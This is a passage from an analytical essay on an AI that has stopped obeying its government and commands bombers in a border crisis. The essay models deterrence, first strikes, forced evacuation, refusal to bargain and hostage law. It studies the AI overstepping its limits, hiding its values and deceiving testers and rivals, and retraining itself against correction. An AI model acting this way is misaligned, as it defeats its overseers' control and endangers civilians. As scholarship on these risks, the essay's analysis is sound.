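| Advance and leave the missiles alone | −6 | −30 |
| Disarm the rival, leaving *s* at 0.3 | −6 | −24 |
| Disarm the rival, leaving *s* at 0.05 | 4 | 1 |

If a disarming attack would leave *s* at 0.3, an AI with *w* = 8 does best by holding back. If the attack would leave *s* at 0.05, attacking is best, and its value is 8 higher than that of holding back. Raising *w* to 20 lowers the value of both options, because both leave the city in some danger, but it lowers the value of holding back more. The difference grows to 11, so greater concern for the city can make a first strike more likely.

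This happens because holding back still leaves half a million expected deaths, while a reliable attack leaves 250,000. If *G* were zero, so that the AI had nothing to gain from advancing, concern alone would still lead it to attack the missiles once *w* exceeded 16.

A less reliable attack reverses the effect. With *s* at 0.2, the AI with *w* = 8 attacks and the AI with *w* = 20 holds back. Concern restrains the AI only when *s* is below *r*.

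In the usual theory of nuclear deterrence, a side that stands to lose more from war needs a larger gain before it will strike first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this in which waiting is almost perfectly safe. In the present model, the AI prefers disarming to restraint if *G* exceeds *C* + *wH*(*s* − *r*). When *s* is 0.05 and waiting carries no risk (*r* = 0), raising *w* from 8 to 20 raises the required gain from 6 to 9, as the usual theory predicts. When *r* is 0.1, the same increase in *w* lowers the required gain from 2 to −1.

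The result also qualifies the common view that an aligned AI has no reason to fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI that can either tolerate a constant risk of shutdown or take a one-off loss to seize control. If the AI earns one unit of reward per step, discounts the future by 1 percent a step and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown each step, cooperating is worth about 50 units and seizing control is worth 99 minus the loss. It therefore fights unless the loss is above about 49 units. The paper concludes that an aligned AI would not fight, because harming people would make the loss too large. That may be right for an AI that cares about everyone its attack would hurt, but the AI in the opening case may care about only one population, and the attack would fall on another.

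How low the AI could get *s* is very uncertain. Suppose the rival has ten missiles, fires every one that survives, and needs only one to get through. If the AI has a 90 percent chance of destroying each, independently of the others, at least one survives 65 percent of the time, so *s* is 0.65. Getting *s* down to 0.05 would take a 99.5 percent chance against each missile. If the AI could also shoot down 90 percent of the missiles launched, *s* would fall from 0.65 to just under 0.10. The blogger pimpale also notes, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, that better defences let an attacker tolerate an imperfect first strike.

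No country can count on such numbers today. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker doesn't know where all the opposing launchers and submarines are, and has no missiles fast and accurate enough to destroy silos before they can fire. The closest recent example is Israel's conventional attack on Iran's missile force in 2025. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Israel spent years preparing the attack and smuggled drones into Iran. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, a third of the total. Iran's first two waves of retaliation contained 150 ballistic missiles, and later waves contained only tens.

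That was a considerable success against conventional warheads, but would have been a disaster against nuclear ones. It didn't end the danger either. Scanlon (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* that during the 2026 war Iran hit radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases in five countries. CSIS also modelled an American nuclear strike on the larger force that China may have in the 2030s. If that force were on high alert, up to 22 mobile launchers would survive, with fewer than 30 working warheads among them.

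AI might change this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, suggest that it could make submarines and mobile missiles much easier to find, and that autonomous weapons could disable command systems very quickly. The political scientist James Fearon doubts it, arguing that countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report both views and think humans may be unable to settle the question, much as gorillas could not work out how humans might defeat them. A small neighbour would presumably be easier to disarm than China. The AI might also secretly disable some missiles with a cyberattack, but the rival could then go on making threats it could no longer carry out.

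A rival that knew it was vulnerable would have to decide how to respond. *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) defines the critical risk as how likely an enemy attack must seem before a government prefers to strike first. For an AI that gains nothing from advancing, the critical risk is *s* + *C*/*wH*. It is 0.15 when *w* is 8 and 0.09 when *w* is 20, so if *r* is 0.1, only the AI with a *w* of 20 would attack.

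Ellsberg advised raising the opponent's critical risk by making one's own forces harder to destroy, without making them much better at striking first. If the rival hid its missiles well enough to raise *s* from 0.05 to 0.15, the second AI's critical risk would rise to 0.19 and it would wait. As an example of what to avoid, Ellsberg cited putting exposed, slow-reacting missiles in Europe. A surprise attack could easily destroy them, so they would do little to deter one, but they would frighten the Soviets by making an American first strike more effective.

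A frightened rival might instead fire before it lost its missiles. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, compares surprise attack to meeting an armed burglar downstairs. Neither person wants to shoot, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. When he worked through the mathematics, however, Schelling found that this fear doesn't build on itself if both sides know the basic chance that the other will attack irrationally. Somebody strikes only if that chance is high enough by itself, and worrying about the other's worry doesn't make a strike more likely.

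Warning systems can restart the spiral. A government that expects an attack will usually act on weaker evidence of one, which makes it more likely to launch because of a false alarm. Its opponent then has more to fear, so it too acts on weaker evidence. If the rival's nervousness raised *r* from 0.1 to 0.2, the advantage of a reliable disarming attack over restraint would grow from 8 to 12 for an AI with *w* = 8.

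Schelling found that a player can gain by giving up its ability to surprise an opponent. In one example, the opponent has a 60 percent chance of attacking irrationally. The player strikes first because surprise gives it an advantage, and both do badly. If it could not surprise the opponent, it would wait, and both would do better. The AI could try something similar by withdrawing the aircraft that hunt for launchers in view of the rival. The AI would then have to rely on the rival's restraint.

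### Moving or sheltering the residents

The AI could also reduce *H*, the number of people at risk, by evacuating people or putting them in shelters. In the original example, *w* has to exceed 6.67 for the threat to work. Halving *H* doubles that threshold to 13.33. Missile defences that halved both *q* and *r* would have the same effect.

A partial evacuation can leave the residents worse off. With all 5 million in the city, the AI with *w* = 8 holds back, and expected deaths are half a million. If half of them are evacuated, advancing is worth 2 and holding back is worth −2, so the AI advances. The remaining 2.5 million people then face a 40 percent chance of a strike, and expected deaths rise to a million. If the AI is going to advance, the evacuation lowers expected deaths only if it moves more than three-quarters of the residents.

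Any resident who leaves the city is safer, whatever the others do, but once about 830,000 have left, the threat no longer restrains the AI, and everyone still there is in four times as much danger as before. A government that didn't want the war might try to keep people in the city to restrain its own AI.

The rival would see the evacuation and might threaten another city instead, or something that can't be moved, such as farmland, although threatening farmland would only work on an AI that valued territory. It might also strike while its threat still had some force, or conclude that the AI was clearing the city because it was preparing to attack. Ellsberg listed civil defence among the measures a government should judge by their effect on the enemy's expectations as well as by the lives they might save. Evacuating slowly while pulling the bombers back would probably look less threatening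 than emptying the city overnight.

The residents might refuse to leave. The AI commands aircraft and missiles but not the police, so to force them out it would have to frighten them or make the city unliveable, perhaps by bombing the power supply. It could also confine them in metro tunnels and post drones at the exits. An AI that no longer cared about anything except the number of living citizens would object to none of this unless people died, and some probably would. If the move killed one evacuee in a thousand, mostly the old and the ill, 2,500 of the 2.5 million would die even if the rival had been bluffing.

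Some arguments favor forcing residents to evacuate. The residents can't judge the rival's intentions as well as the AI can, there may be no time to explain, and someone else has to decide for children anyway. Governments also order evacuations. But residents can challenge a government in court or vote it out, and they could do neither to an AI that had stopped obeying anyone.

The AI's reason for wanting residents to leave also matters. If it planned to hold back anyway, evacuating half the city would cut expected deaths from 500,000 to 250,000, and the residents might well have agreed to that if asked. But if it wanted them gone so that it could advance, it would be uprooting them for a war that many of them may oppose. A public warning with optional transport would respect their choice in either case, but fewer people would probably leave.

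### Refusing to bargain

A rule against yielding helps the AI only if it prevents enough threats. The most familiar example is the refusal to negotiate with hostage-takers, which is based on the argument that they will stop taking hostages if they can't win anything.

*To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) examines when a government would want to commit in advance to never conceding to hostage-takers. *Terrorism & game theory* (Sandler and Arce, 2003) describes the game. The government first decides how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to seize hostages is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to try. If they succeed, the government either concedes or refuses. It doesn't know beforehand how bad the consequences of refusing will be, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture.

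Lapan and Sandler showed that the simple argument depends on four conditions, each of which is doubtful for the AI as well.

| What the policy needs | Why it may fail for the AI |
|---|---|
| The hostage-taker believes the pledge | The rival has just watched the AI abandon its orders |
| The government knows in advance what refusing would cost | The AI doesn't know which city the rival will choose |
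| The hostage-taker gains only if it wins a concession | The rival may also want to destroy the city's factories or impress its own public |
| Security is good enough to make hostage-taking fail | The rival's missiles can already reach the city |

A government may sincerely promise never to negotiate with terrorists, but it will break that promise if the hostage is so valuable that refusing would be worse than conceding. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, meaning that the best plan beforehand is no longer the best choice once someone has been taken. Sandler and Arce mention that the Reagan administration traded arms for Americans held hostage in Lebanon, and that Israel was prepared to release prisoners to save schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974.

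The same thing can happen to the AI. If the rival threatens a town of a million people, defying the threat adds 2.4 to the expected losses of an AI with *w* = 8, less than the 10 it gains by advancing. For the city of 5 million, it adds 12. The AI would want to break its pledge for any city of more than about 4.2 million people, so a rival that doubted the pledge would have a reason to threaten the largest city it could reach.

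The evidence on whether giving in to kidnappers encourages more kidnapping is mixed. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, estimated that terrorists' successes in negotiation encouraged 64 to 87 percent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26 to 57 percent more between 1978 and 2013. But New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens terrorists took. The United States, which refuses to pay, had the most citizens taken hostage after 2001, with 225.

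Counts like these don't allow for how many Americans were travelling in dangerous places, so they can't show that refusing concessions is useless. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, Jenkins (2018) gives a plausible reading based on work that began at the RAND Corporation in 1972: there is some evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping and much less that refusing them deters it. Kidnappers may not know the policy or believe it, and they often seize whoever is available. A neighbouring government should at least know about the AI's pledge and would choose its target deliberately, so deterrence is somewhat more likely to work against it than against kidnappers.

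If the pledge fails to deter, the hostages suffer. In March 1973, terrorists holding two American diplomats in Khartoum demanded the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin, among others. President Nixon said at a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail, and a few hours after hearing this the terrorists killed both diplomats and a Belgian official. Jenkins traces the American policy to Nixon's answer. According to New America, al-Qaeda and its affiliates freed more than three-quarters of the 130 Westerners they took, but only two of the eight Americans. The kidnappers' hostility to the United States probably explains part of that difference. In the AI's case, sticking to the pledge after the rival had made its threat would add 1.5 million expected deaths.

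Refusing to talk may also make an attack more likely. *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question* presents a model in which strictly refusing to negotiate never reduces a government's losses, and democratic governments are more likely to pre-empt when they can't negotiate. An AI that had ruled out bargaining could still hold back, but it would have fewer ways to end the crisis, so disarming the rival might look better.

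An AI might be able to bind itself to a pledge not to give in more firmly than a government can. Governments are bad at this. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling says that a decision in a crisis can depend on who happens to be in the room, so no government has a firm policy for every contingency. Public pressure and secrecy also make a government's pledge less reliable. The Reagan administration, for instance, could deny in public what it was doing in private. Sandler and Arce suggest that a constitutional amendment or a severe punishment for breaking the pledge might hold a government to it.

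An AI might have better ways to make its refusal credible. It could remove its own ability to order a withdrawal, or hand the launchers to a simple program that ignores threats. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might allow countries to make binding commitments, which would open new ways to cooperate and to coerce. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because humans have less control over whether it is carried out. A refusal to yield might gain credibility in the same way.

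However, the rival has to believe that the commitment is real and will last. The AI was supposed to obey its government, and that constraint failed. Its technicians might regain control and cancel the rule. The AI could also show the rival one program while running another, or keep a copy that could still negotiate. A government that refuses kidnappers' demands can build a reputation over decades, but the AI may face only one crisis of this kind. It could probably bind itself more tightly than a government could, but it would have more trouble proving it, and an unproved commitment would endanger the residents without protecting them.

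### Hiding the concern or giving it up

The AI could also hide its concern for civilians, ideally starting before any crisis, so that the rival never thought of threatening the city. It could leave casualties out of its messages, answer questions as an indifferent AI would, and erase records of exercises in which it gave up ground to save civilians. Rendall and colleagues note that an AI with goals of its own has reason to deceive its designers, and that current systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour.

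Staying silent does the residents little harm, but pretending to be indifferent to them in a crisis could do a great deal. An indifferent AI would advance despite the threat to the city, so an AI pretending to be indifferent would have to advance too, which raises the chance of a strike from 10 to 40 percent. Threats against small towns would not reveal the pretense, because an AI with *w* = 8 would defy them anyway. The home state might expose the pretense by testing an older copy of the AI.

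It is also not clear that fooling the rival would make the residents safer. If the rival believes it can't reach anything the AI values, it has no reason to make threats and may use force instead. In Saklakov's model, if an AI loses nothing by fighting, humans who know this will try to shut it down first, and no stable peace is possible. The rival might therefore bomb the AI's data centres, including any in the city, and it would gain no leverage by sparing the people nearby.

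The AI could go further and remove its concern for the city by retraining itself until *w* was zero. It would then have no reason to give way, and a rival that knew this would gain nothing by threatening the city. Judged by its current values, the AI might even prefer retraining and advancing to holding back. If *z* is the chance that the rival destroys the city anyway, an AI with *w* = 8 would prefer it when *z* is below 0.35, and one with *w* = 20 would prefer it when *z* is below 0.2.

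But the calculation covers only one crisis. Afterwards the AI would have no reason to evacuate the city, defend it from anyone else, or avoid killing its residents in its own operations, except where they were useful to it. If the AI was advancing to protect them, it would have given up its reason to advance. The rival would also have trouble confirming the change, because an AI that still cared about the residents would have every reason to claim it didn't. A surrogate goal is an attempt to get the same protection from threats without giving up the concern, by giving threateners something harmless to target.

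## What kind of hostages the population would be, and whether the threat is lawful

As long as the AI keeps its concern for the residents, the rival can hold them hostage from a distance. Strategists noticed early that nuclear weapons made this possible. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, likened the standoff between two nuclear powers to "an exchange of hostages". He thought this had advantages, because a weapon that can destroy cities but can't hit the enemy's missiles gives its owner little temptation to strike first, and neither side has to trust the other. He pointed out that ancient despots managed relations with rulers they hated by exchanging hostages, drinking wine from the same glass and meeting in public, where neither could massacre the other.

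In the opening case, nobody has exchanged anything. Only one population is at risk, and the party under pressure is not its government.

### Four kinds of hostage

A medieval lord who gave his son as a pledge handed the boy to the other side, and could keep him safe by keeping his word. Such pledges sometimes failed. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's second son, William, to guarantee an agreement and then left with his army. John meanwhile brought in supplies and hired troops. When Stephen came back and threatened to kill William, John replied that he still had William's brother, and the hammer and anvil to forge more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to kill the boy.

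Friedman thinks the king overestimated how much the hostage mattered to the man who gave him. The rival could make the same mistake with an AI that cares only about the population's size, because that AI could also expect births to replace the dead.

A kidnapper takes the hostage by force and demands something from a family, an employer or a government. Meeting the demand may end the danger, and so may a rescue. Walzer (1977) explains in *Just and Unjust Wars* that a population under nuclear threat is in a different position. In the Franco-Prussian War, German officers made civilians ride on military trains to deter saboteurs, but nuclear weapons let a government threaten millions of people without confining any of them, so they go on leading normal lives and mostly forget the threat.

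| | Treaty hostage | Ransom hostage | Population under mutual nuclear threat | Residents in the opening case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds them? | The treaty partner | The kidnapper | Nobody | Nobody |
| Who is under pressure? | The lord who gave them | A family, employer or government | Their own government | The AI |
| Does that party answer to them? | Rarely | Sometimes | Partly, in a democracy | No |
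| Who can end the danger? | The lord, by keeping his word, or the holder | Whoever can pay or rescue them, or the kidnapper | The two governments | The rival, or the AI if the rival keeps its promise |

### How new this position is

People under an ordinary nuclear threat have a government that can give in. In 1962 Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis by agreeing to remove Soviet missiles from Cuba. In the opening case, the home government could accept every demand the rival made, but the bombers would still fly. Neither the residents nor anyone they elect can remove the AI or tell it what to do.

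But the subjects of a dictator are in much the same position, and foreign governments have threatened them many times. McGillivray and Smith (2000) note that American leaders have long claimed to be friends of a country's people and to quarrel only with its leadership. At the start of the Kosovo air campaign, President Clinton said that the United States and NATO had no quarrel with the Serbian people, but NATO still bombed Serbia.

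A dictator can at least comply, and other people can remove one. McGillivray and Smith add that few people expected the American policy of targeting Iraq to continue once Saddam Hussein left office. An AI doesn't grow old, and if its bombers have no crews, nobody aboard can mutiny. But the residents, unlike a dictator's subjects, have a government that agrees with them. It could help the rival stop the AI by revealing where the launchers are, or give the AI less to fight about by handing over the province the AI is fighting for, but the government still couldn't order the forces home.

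The claim that the residents' situation is new is therefore only partly right. People have long lived at the mercy of unaccountable rulers. The new part seems to be that no human on the residents' side can do what the rival demands.

The residents are also in danger because the AI cares about them. Similarly, parents' love makes a child worth kidnapping, and the child has no say in whether they pay the ransom. But the police or a court can sometimes overrule parents who are making a terrible decision, and nobody can overrule the AI.

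### The rival's stake in the AI's concern

The rival wants the residents to stay exposed, and it also has a reason to want the AI's concern for them to last, which is odd for a government facing an enemy weapon.

Suppose the home state's technicians try to retrain the AI. If they restore its obedience, the rival can deal with a government that doesn't want the war. But they might only partly succeed. With the numbers used earlier (a gain of 10 from advancing, 5 million residents, and a chance of a strike of 0.4 if the AI advances and 0.1 if it holds back), the threat works only if *w*, the weight the AI gives to each million deaths, exceeds 6.67. If a botched repair lowered *w* from 8 to 6, an AI that had been holding back would advance. The rival might reasonably warn the technicians to leave the AI alone, and the home government would then have to choose between regaining control of its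 forces and keeping the city safe in the meantime.

If the standoff went on for years, the rival might come to prefer it. A cautious AI that cared about the residents could be an easier neighbour than an aggressive human government with the same missiles. The rival would then have a motive to obstruct even a repair that was likely to succeed, and the residents would remain hostages for as long as the arrangement suited both the AI and the rival.

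### If the AI threatens the rival's people in return

The AI might respond by threatening the rival's capital. This would make the case more like Schelling's exchange of hostages, and it should make the rival less willing to strike, but it is harder to say whether it would make the residents safer.

Suppose the counter-threat cuts the chance of a strike from 0.4 to 0.2 if the AI advances, and from 0.1 to 0.02 if it holds back. The gap between the two chances narrows from 0.3 to 0.18, so *w* must now exceed 11.1 for the AI to hold back. An AI with *w* = 20 still holds back, and the residents' expected deaths fall from 500,000 to 100,000. An AI with *w* = 8 was holding back before but now advances, and expected deaths double to a million. A threat the AI makes to protect the city could therefore leave the city in more danger, because it also gives the AI less reason to hold back.

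The two populations would also differ in their political influence. If the rival is a democracy, its citizens can press their government to compromise, while the home state's residents can only hope that the AI takes their wishes into account.

By Schelling's reasoning, an AI that does want a stable standoff should target the rival's cities rather than its missiles, because targeting the missiles gives the rival a reason to fire them early. Schelling knew that this reverses the usual moral ranking of targets, and wrote that "inhumane" weapons acquire virtue when their only possible use is to deter.

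He also thought enemies could settle on limits without signing anything. When he was writing, the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped testing nuclear weapons for some time without a formal agreement, probably in part because each expected the other to resume if it did. The AI and the rival could do something similar, with the bombers staying on the ground as long as the rival's launchers stay in their garrisons. Each could watch what the other did, so neither would have to trust what the other said.

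### Hostages as security for a promise

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson 1983) distinguishes commitments that support alliances and trade from threats meant to gain an advantage over a rival. An exposed city could serve either purpose. The rival can threaten the city to deter the AI, but the AI's reluctance to lose it might also give the rival a reason to believe the AI's promises.

In one of Schelling's examples, a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would gladly promise not to, but nothing would hold him to that promise once he is free. If the prisoner has done something shameful, both are better off if he confesses it, because the kidnapper can then punish him for talking by revealing it.

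Raub (2009), in *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, puts the idea into a simple game. One player decides whether to trust another, who then keeps faith or cheats. Cheating pays the second player *T*, and keeping faith pays the smaller amount *R*. The first player foresees the cheating and refuses to trust, although both would have preferred trust that the second player honoured. Now let the second player begin by posting a hostage, worth *K* to that player, which is lost by cheating. Keeping faith is then the better choice if

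*K* > *T* − *R*.

Suppose the rival offers to stop attacking the AI's data centres if the AI promises to stay behind the border, and the AI would gain 10 by breaking that promise. If the city is the hostage, *K* is *w* times the extra deaths the AI expects from breaking its word, or 8 × 1.5 = 12. This is more than 10, so the rival can believe the promise. If *w* were 5, *K* would be only 7.5, and the rival could not believe it. This condition is the same as the earlier one for deterrence, written with different letters, so the rival can believe the AI's promise in exactly the cases where the rival's threat would have worked.

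An AI's known concern for the population could therefore ease one of the problems Goldstein identified, which is that an AI growing in strength can't easily promise not to use that strength later. But the solution may not last. If new aircraft raised the AI's gain from advancing to 15, a loss of 12 would no longer be enough to make it keep its promise.

Raub's fuller model allows for accidents, in which a player keeps its promise and loses the hostage anyway, so a hostage can be too valuable to post. Suppose that leaving the city exposed under such a deal carries a 10 percent chance that the rival destroys it by mistake or in bad faith. The expected loss is 4 for an AI with *w* = 8 and 10 for one with *w* = 20. If the deal is otherwise worth 6 to each, the first accepts it and the second refuses, even though the second AI's promises would be more believable.

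The rival would also have to find out what *w* is, and posting the hostage might not help. In Raub's model, posting a hostage shows that someone is reliable only if a reliable person would lose less by it than an unreliable one. Buying a house near a new job shows that an employee is reliable, because someone who already expects to leave would lose more by buying. An AI that left the city undefended would not show that it cared about the residents, because an indifferent AI could do the same and lose nothing. Giving up territory to rescue residents would be better evidence.

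Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, tested predictions from a model of this kind in several experiments, and the results supported it. They reported related experiments in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (1993), using the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. Reviewing this and later work, Raub concluded that hostages had a strong effect on trust and cooperation when they compensated the injured party. This gives little reason to expect the same effect from threatening a population, because a rival that destroys a city after a broken promise doesn't recover any of its loss, as a company does when it keeps a deposit.

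A more basic difference is that the AI would be pledging other people's lives, in a deal they might never hear about, whereas Schelling's prisoner pledges his own reputation and Raub's employee pledges money or a house. The AI could instead pledge some of its own aircraft by parking them where the rival could destroy them. This would bind it just as well if it valued the aircraft at more than 10.

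### What the law on hostages covers

The rival is not a hostage-taker in law, even if the residents are called hostages. The main treaty is the United Nations' *International Convention against the Taking of Hostages* (1979), which has 176 parties. It applies to a person who "seizes or detains" somebody and threatens to kill, injure or go on detaining them in order to compel a third party to act or refrain from acting. The rival has not seized or detained the residents, because they are at home and can go where they like, even though its missiles can reach them.

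Article 3 of the Convention is written for the same kind of captive. It requires the state where the offender is holding a hostage to do what it can to secure the hostage's release. The residents are already in their own country, with no place of captivity to be released from. The argument that they are detained would be stronger if the rival announced it would strike as soon as people began to leave, much as General Scott promised to fire on anyone leaving Vera Cruz. A lawyer could then say that the rival was confining the residents by force, though this would still stretch the usual meaning of "detain".

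A second difficulty is that the treaty's third party must be a state, an intergovernmental organisation, a natural or juridical person, or a group of persons. An AI is none of these unless a legal system has made it a juridical person, as legal systems do with companies. The rival's accusers could reply that the AI is part of the home state's armed forces, so compelling the AI means compelling the state. But the home state already wants the advance to stop, so it is strange to say that the threat compels it.

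The Convention also does not apply in armed conflicts where the Geneva Conventions already oblige states to prosecute or hand over the hostage-taker. Article 34 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 bans taking hostages, but it belongs to a part of the treaty that mainly protects people in the hands of a foreign party to the conflict or an occupying power. Article 34 would clearly apply if the rival's army occupied the port and threatened to shoot its residents unless the AI withdrew, but it is a poor fit for a threat made from across the border, when the residents are not in the rival's hands.

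### What the law on attacks covers

The rules on attacking civilians are a much greater obstacle for the rival. Article 51 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains three relevant bans.

The first prohibition is on making civilians the object of attack. Destroying a city to punish an AI for advancing would plainly violate it, because the purpose would be to kill civilians.

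Another ban covers threats of violence whose primary purpose is to spread terror among civilians. The rival has a defence that an ordinary nuclear power might lack, because it wants to restrain the AI and could send the warning privately, without the residents ever learning of it. The ban more clearly covers a threat meant to frighten voters into restraining their government. This result is uncomfortable, because residents who don't know about the threat are in no less danger.

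Article 51 also bans reprisals against civilians. A reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy stop its own unlawful acts. Some states have claimed exceptions to the ban. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it reserved the right to respond with otherwise forbidden measures if an enemy made serious and deliberate attacks on its civilians, but only after warning the enemy and only to make those attacks stop.

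Even a rival with that reservation could not rely on it in the opening case, where the AI has moved its forces forward but has not attacked any civilians. If the AI later bombed the rival's cities, the reservation might apply, but it would work badly because it depends on an enemy that can receive a warning and then change its conduct. The home government could receive the warning, but only the AI could act on it, and the AI is not a party to any treaty.

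Some nuclear powers are not bound by all of the Protocol's rules. The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Britain and France declared that they did not regard its new rules as covering nuclear weapons. All three are still bound by the rule against aiming at civilians, because it is also part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

In its 1996 advisory opinion on the threat or use of nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. It applied the same reasoning to the laws of war. On this view, the rival can't defend its threat by saying that it was a bluff or that it worked.

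The Court was less definite about nuclear weapons themselves. It found that using or threatening to use them would generally be contrary to the law of armed conflict, but it could not say whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on that paragraph, and the president's casting vote decided it. A rival facing an AI that could destroy it would cite this passage. It would help the rival less in a border crisis over a province, and the Court did not say that a state fighting for survival may aim at civilians. The opinion was also advisory, so it is not binding.

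The threat in the opening case is therefore probably unlawful, though not as hostage-taking. If the AI knows the law and thinks the rival respects it, the threat is also less believable. The rival might then name a military target inside the city, such as the aircraft repair works at the port, as American officials did with Soviet industry. An attack on the works could be lawful if the expected civilian deaths were not excessive compared with the military advantage. But an AI that had moved its repairs elsewhere would not hold back to protect the old works. The threat would deter it only because of the civilian deaths, which the rival would claim not to intend.

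### Babies on the bumper

The theologian Paul Ramsey, who spent years on this problem, asked readers to imagine a holiday weekend without road deaths because every driver had found a baby tied to the front bumper. He wrote that this would be no way to regulate traffic even if it worked perfectly, because it makes innocent lives the object of attack and uses them to restrain the drivers.

Walzer, who quotes the story, thinks it differs from nuclear deterrence in two ways. The babies are prisoners, while people under nuclear deterrence can live as they please, so deterrence can't be condemned for how it affects their daily lives. Nobody in the story means to kill the babies, whereas deterrence depends on people who stand ready to kill. Walzer prefers to imagine a state that prevents murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. The officials might hate the policy and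 never have to carry it out, but it would still be wrong, because they had committed themselves to murder.

Walzer's version fits the residents better, since they are free to move about and the rival does mean to kill them if the AI advances. But Ramsey's better reflects how little influence they have over the AI. A baby on a bumper has no influence over the driver, whereas a murderer's friends might at least talk to the murderer.

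To avoid the wrong of threatening civilians, Ramsey proposed aiming only at military targets and leaving the enemy to infer that civilians nearby would die. Walzer replied that a strategist who relies on those deaths to deter the enemy must take responsibility for them, whatever the missiles are aimed at. The same reply applies to a rival that names only the repair works as its target but counts on the AI to realise that people living nearby would die.

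Yet Walzer did not call for giving up nuclear deterrence. He thought its threats were immoral, but that a state had no other defence against an enemy willing to use the bomb and could not be expected to put itself at that enemy's mercy. His argument would cover a rival that the AI could otherwise destroy or subjugate, but not one that could stop the advance with better air defences or that stood to lose only a strip of borderland.

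### Intending what it would be wrong to do

In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka gives a more direct defence, which he first published in 1978. Most people accept that if an act would be wrong, intending to do it is also wrong. Kavka thinks deterrence is an exception because the intention to retaliate has effects of its own. It changes what the enemy does, and if deterrence succeeds, there is never an occasion to retaliate. A government might therefore be right to intend retaliation even if carrying it out would be wrong.

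Kavka limits the argument to cases that meet four conditions. A bluff would probably fail, so the government has to intend the retaliation. The intention would very likely prevent the offence. The stakes are enormous, and the expected benefits of having the intention substantially outweigh the expected harms. Carrying it out would clearly be wrong.

The rival may well meet the first condition, because an AI that reads the rival's communications could detect a bluff. The second is doubtful, because nobody knows whether the AI cares about the residents. The third depends on the second, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the rival would strike the city only if it had made the threat. As in the made-up experiment described earlier, the threat lowers the chance that the AI advances from 80 percent to 45 percent if it cares about the residents, and to 75 percent if it is indifferent.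 The chance of a strike is still 40 percent if the AI advances and 10 percent if it doesn't.

| The AI | Fall in the chance of an advance | Expected deaths in the city | Threat saves lives overall only if an advance would kill more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the residents | 35 points | 1.2 million | 3.4 million people |
| Equally likely to care or not | 20 points | 1.4 million | 7 million people |
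| Is indifferent | 5 points | 1.6 million | 32.5 million people |

The last column counts deaths from the war itself, not from the strike on the city. If a rival expected a nuclear attack on several of its own cities, it might be able to satisfy Kavka's third condition even without knowing which AI it faced. An ordinary border war would not satisfy the condition, even if the rival was sure the AI cared about the hostages.

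Kavka adds that decent leaders who know retaliation would be wrong may be unable to intend it without first becoming worse people. They could instead hand the decision to someone vengeful, or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Using a machine would be particularly dangerous here, because machines would then control both the advance and the reply. It would not relieve the leaders of blame either. Walzer concludes that if a computer answered any attack automatically, the people who designed it and ordered its use would be responsible for the second attack.

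Some opponents of nuclear deterrence do not object to the intention behind it. McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, rejects that objection and finds it bizarre to worry about what deterrence does to the character of presidents and prime ministers. McMahan sees its main victims as the people who would die if it failed. Nye (2023), in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, likewise treats the moral task as lowering risk. Deterrence needs some prospect that a government will use its weapons, but if using them becomes too easy, the results could be highly immoral. For the rival, lowering the risk would mean making the threat only when it has good evidence that the AI cares about the population, and preparing a way to call off the strike if the AI starts to withdraw.

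### When the people had no control

Walzer doubts that citizens share responsibility for what their country does, even in a democracy, though some defenders of threats against cities claim they do. He argues that in a large state, distant officials make the decisions and most citizens know little about them, so few are to blame for an aggressive war. He places more of the burden on well-informed people who could have opposed the war and didn't, because he thinks a person's duty to act grows with their ability to act.

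By that standard the residents are not responsible for the advance, because they can do nothing about it. *Nuclear Intentions* (Dworkin 1985) points out that even on a very broad view of collective responsibility, people in other countries who would suffer from the fallout are noncombatants. Once the AI has stopped obeying, the residents are in nearly the same position as those foreigners. Some of them may have voted for the government that gave the AI its missiles, and they could be blamed for recklessness, but not for an attack that the government is trying to stop.

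This changes little for Ramsey and Walzer, who thought killing civilians was wrong regardless. It matters more to anyone who thinks a threat is fairer when it gives people a chance to avoid the harm. Under ordinary deterrence, citizens who don't want their cities destroyed can at least try to restrain their leaders. In the opening case, the rival warns the AI, and the residents bear the consequences of its response.

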